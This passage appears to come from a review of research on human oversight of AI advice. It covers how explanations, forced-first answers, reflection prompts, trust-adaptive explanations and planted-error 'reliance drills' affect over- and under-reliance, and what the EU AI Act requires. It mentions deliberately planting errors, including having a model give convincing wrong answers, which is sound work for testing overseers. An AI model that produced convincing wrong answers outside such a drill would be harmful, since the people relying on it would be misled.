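An explanation given in advance may reduce both misuse and disuse. In another experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students learned beforehand that the ship-steering aid took the navigation rules into account. They followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which seemed to break those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also followed less of its wrong advice (68% compared with 85%). The explanation may not account for all of the difference, because these were separate studies and the researchers had also changed the aid's algorithm.

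The most useful evidence on language models comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. People judged whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

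| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

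Quotations alone reduced disuse without increasing misuse. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but misled people when it was wrong. Two opposing cases avoided that harm but brought no benefit, and Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored them.

The quotations may have been good even where the verdict was wrong, so the second column does not test the effect of bad evidence. An assistant that selects misleading quotations could do more harm than this one did.

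The benefit also disappeared as people got better at the task. By a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the 280 difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than no help. The crossover formula predicts this, because an assistant has to be more accurate to help more skilled people. An organisation that tests an interface on new staff should therefore test it again once they are experienced.

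### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the advice the same but changes how people use it. It requires them to answer before they see the advice, so they cannot adopt it without thinking. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this kind of forced engagement reduced over-reliance. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

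Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer does not prevent misuse or disuse. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed written cases, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then made a final decision. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors who had just reported high trust in it switched to its answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower trust. When it disagreed and was right, doctors with low trust kept their own wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% at higher trust. Every doctor answered first, so the experiment can't show how much the rule helped. The rule might even increase disuse if people become attached to their first answer.

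Designers can add prompts to reflect after the advice, but the wording may matter a great deal. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that a language model had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

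The "what if" group accepted faulty work most often and the "assumptions" group least often. The difference between these two was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. The assumptions group also rejected sound work least often, so general suspicion doesn't seem to explain its lower misuse. Participants still found the "what if" prompt more helpful, which suggests that users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

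The paper's statistics cast doubt on this result. After adjustment for task and personal differences, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without a prompt. But the adjusted model also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. The codes for right and wrong answers may therefore be reversed in the model. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompt. Until the contradiction is resolved, the experiment is weak support for using either prompt.

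### Adjusting help to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason used the link between trust and reliance to decide when to intervene. Their participants were doctors and members of the public answering science questions, with 20 or 30 people in each condition. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If trust fell below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its next answer. If trust rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

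When trust was low, supporting explanations cut the rate at which people rejected correct advice by 13–31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut the rate at which they accepted wrong advice by 10–23%. In both cases the sum of the two rates also fell and final accuracy rose. Always showing explanations worked less well, and showing doctors supporting explanations on every case made them less accurate.

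A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown at moments of low trust, did not help. The message was untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning during the delay.

The fixed thresholds suit only assistants like the ones in the experiment, which were right 71% or 64% of the time. A trust rating of 9 out of 10 was too high for those assistants, but for one that is right 98% of the time, the same rule would raise doubts about advice that people should nearly always follow. A better rule would compare an overseer's trust with the assistant's measured accuracy. It would also need a practical way to measure trust, since few people at work will rate their trust after every decision, and the researchers could not infer it accurately from how people interacted with the AI.

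### Planting test errors

An organisation that does not review accepted outputs can still measure over-reliance by planting errors, since it knows where they are. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors routinely, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. An investigator edits the assistant's output, or instructs a language model to give a convincing wrong answer, and records whether the overseer catches it. Staff who miss the error first get a warning, then training if they keep missing errors.

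The proposal does not include a trial, but other evidence suggests it could work. Anthropic measured misuse the same way, by planting dangerous commands, and Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that seeing even one error can make people check more. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may counter the prevalence effect.

Planted errors measure a group's over-reliance better than an individual's. About 100 planted errors, or five each for 20 overseers, would estimate the group's over-reliance rate to within roughly ten percentage points. But an overseer who catches 80% of errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five, so flagging everyone who misses one would flag most good overseers.

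Drills could also reduce misuse by making people suspicious of everything. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a debriefing after each drill. An organisation would need to count how often people reject correct outputs before and after the drills begin, because a rise in errors caught does not prove better judgement.

An error planted in a drill can cause real harm if staff miss it, so someone must be ready to correct it immediately. Where that is impossible, as in nuclear weapons control, Hunter and colleagues would limit drills to training. They also warn that drills may make staff anxious or lead them to use unmonitored AI systems instead.

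### Changing who decides

Some cases may go better if the overseer never sees the advice, or if the assistant decides alone. For each type of case, let *a* be people's accuracy alone, *b* their accuracy with advice and *r* the assistant's accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, the best arrangement is the one with the highest figure:

- Show the advice if *b* is highest.
- Withhold it if *a* is highest.
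- Let the assistant decide if *r* is highest.

The table applies this to two experiments. In the first row, the figures for people are majority votes among several raters. The other rows combine the caseworkers' measured responses to right and wrong suggestions with two invented error rates.

| Cases | People alone (*a*) | People with advice (*b*) | Assistant alone (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, low AI confidence | 71.3% | 84.5% | 60.5% |
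| Easy benefits questions, 5% of suggestions wrong | 75.0% | 82.6% | 95% |
| Easy benefits questions, 30% of suggestions wrong | 75.0% | 68.7% | 70% |

In the first row, people should see the assistant's evidence. In the second, the chatbot would do best alone, and in the third, the caseworkers would. For the easy questions, showing suggestions would not be the most accurate arrangement at any error rate. The chatbot alone is best when fewer than 25% of its suggestions are wrong, and the caseworkers alone are best above that rate. This assumes that the caseworkers would respond to each suggestion the same way whatever the error rate.

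Jain and colleagues tested dividing fact-checking between an AI and people according to the AI's confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right on 87.7%, and majority votes of unaided people were right on 80.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI decided the sentences where its confidence was above 62% and people decided the other 280. It reached 91.3% when people saw the AI's search results and quotations.

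These gains may be slightly overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences. The people who saw the quotations also did the task later than those who worked unaided, and some had practised in between. In the final round, practised people working unaided brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

The arrangement also leaves some errors that no person would see. The AI decided 1,638 sentences alone and got about 125 wrong, an accuracy of about 92%. If the AI became less accurate while remaining confident, nobody would notice unless someone checked a random sample of its decisions.

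People may readily accept this loss of oversight. In one mode of Zhou's X-ray system, the screener never saw the bags that the system judged safe. Participants found this unacceptable at 70% reliability, but at 90% they rated it above both ordinary alarms. At 90%, the system would still hide about 3 of every 30 forbidden items. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those three a screener would have caught and what harm the items could do.

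When an assistant withholds advice, the display should show this, so that people do not take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them, and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Hunter and colleagues quote this phrase in support of their drills. Article 14 sets no maximum error rate and does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

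Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions, but it does not specify which measure to use. A provider could therefore report only a hit rate and a correct rejection rate, the format that worked worst in Du and colleagues' experiment. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no test for them.

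The most concrete rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This could reduce misuse if the two reviewers make different mistakes, but it will help less if both trust the system too much.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. An organisation could therefore comply even if its overseers rejected half of the assistant's correct advice.
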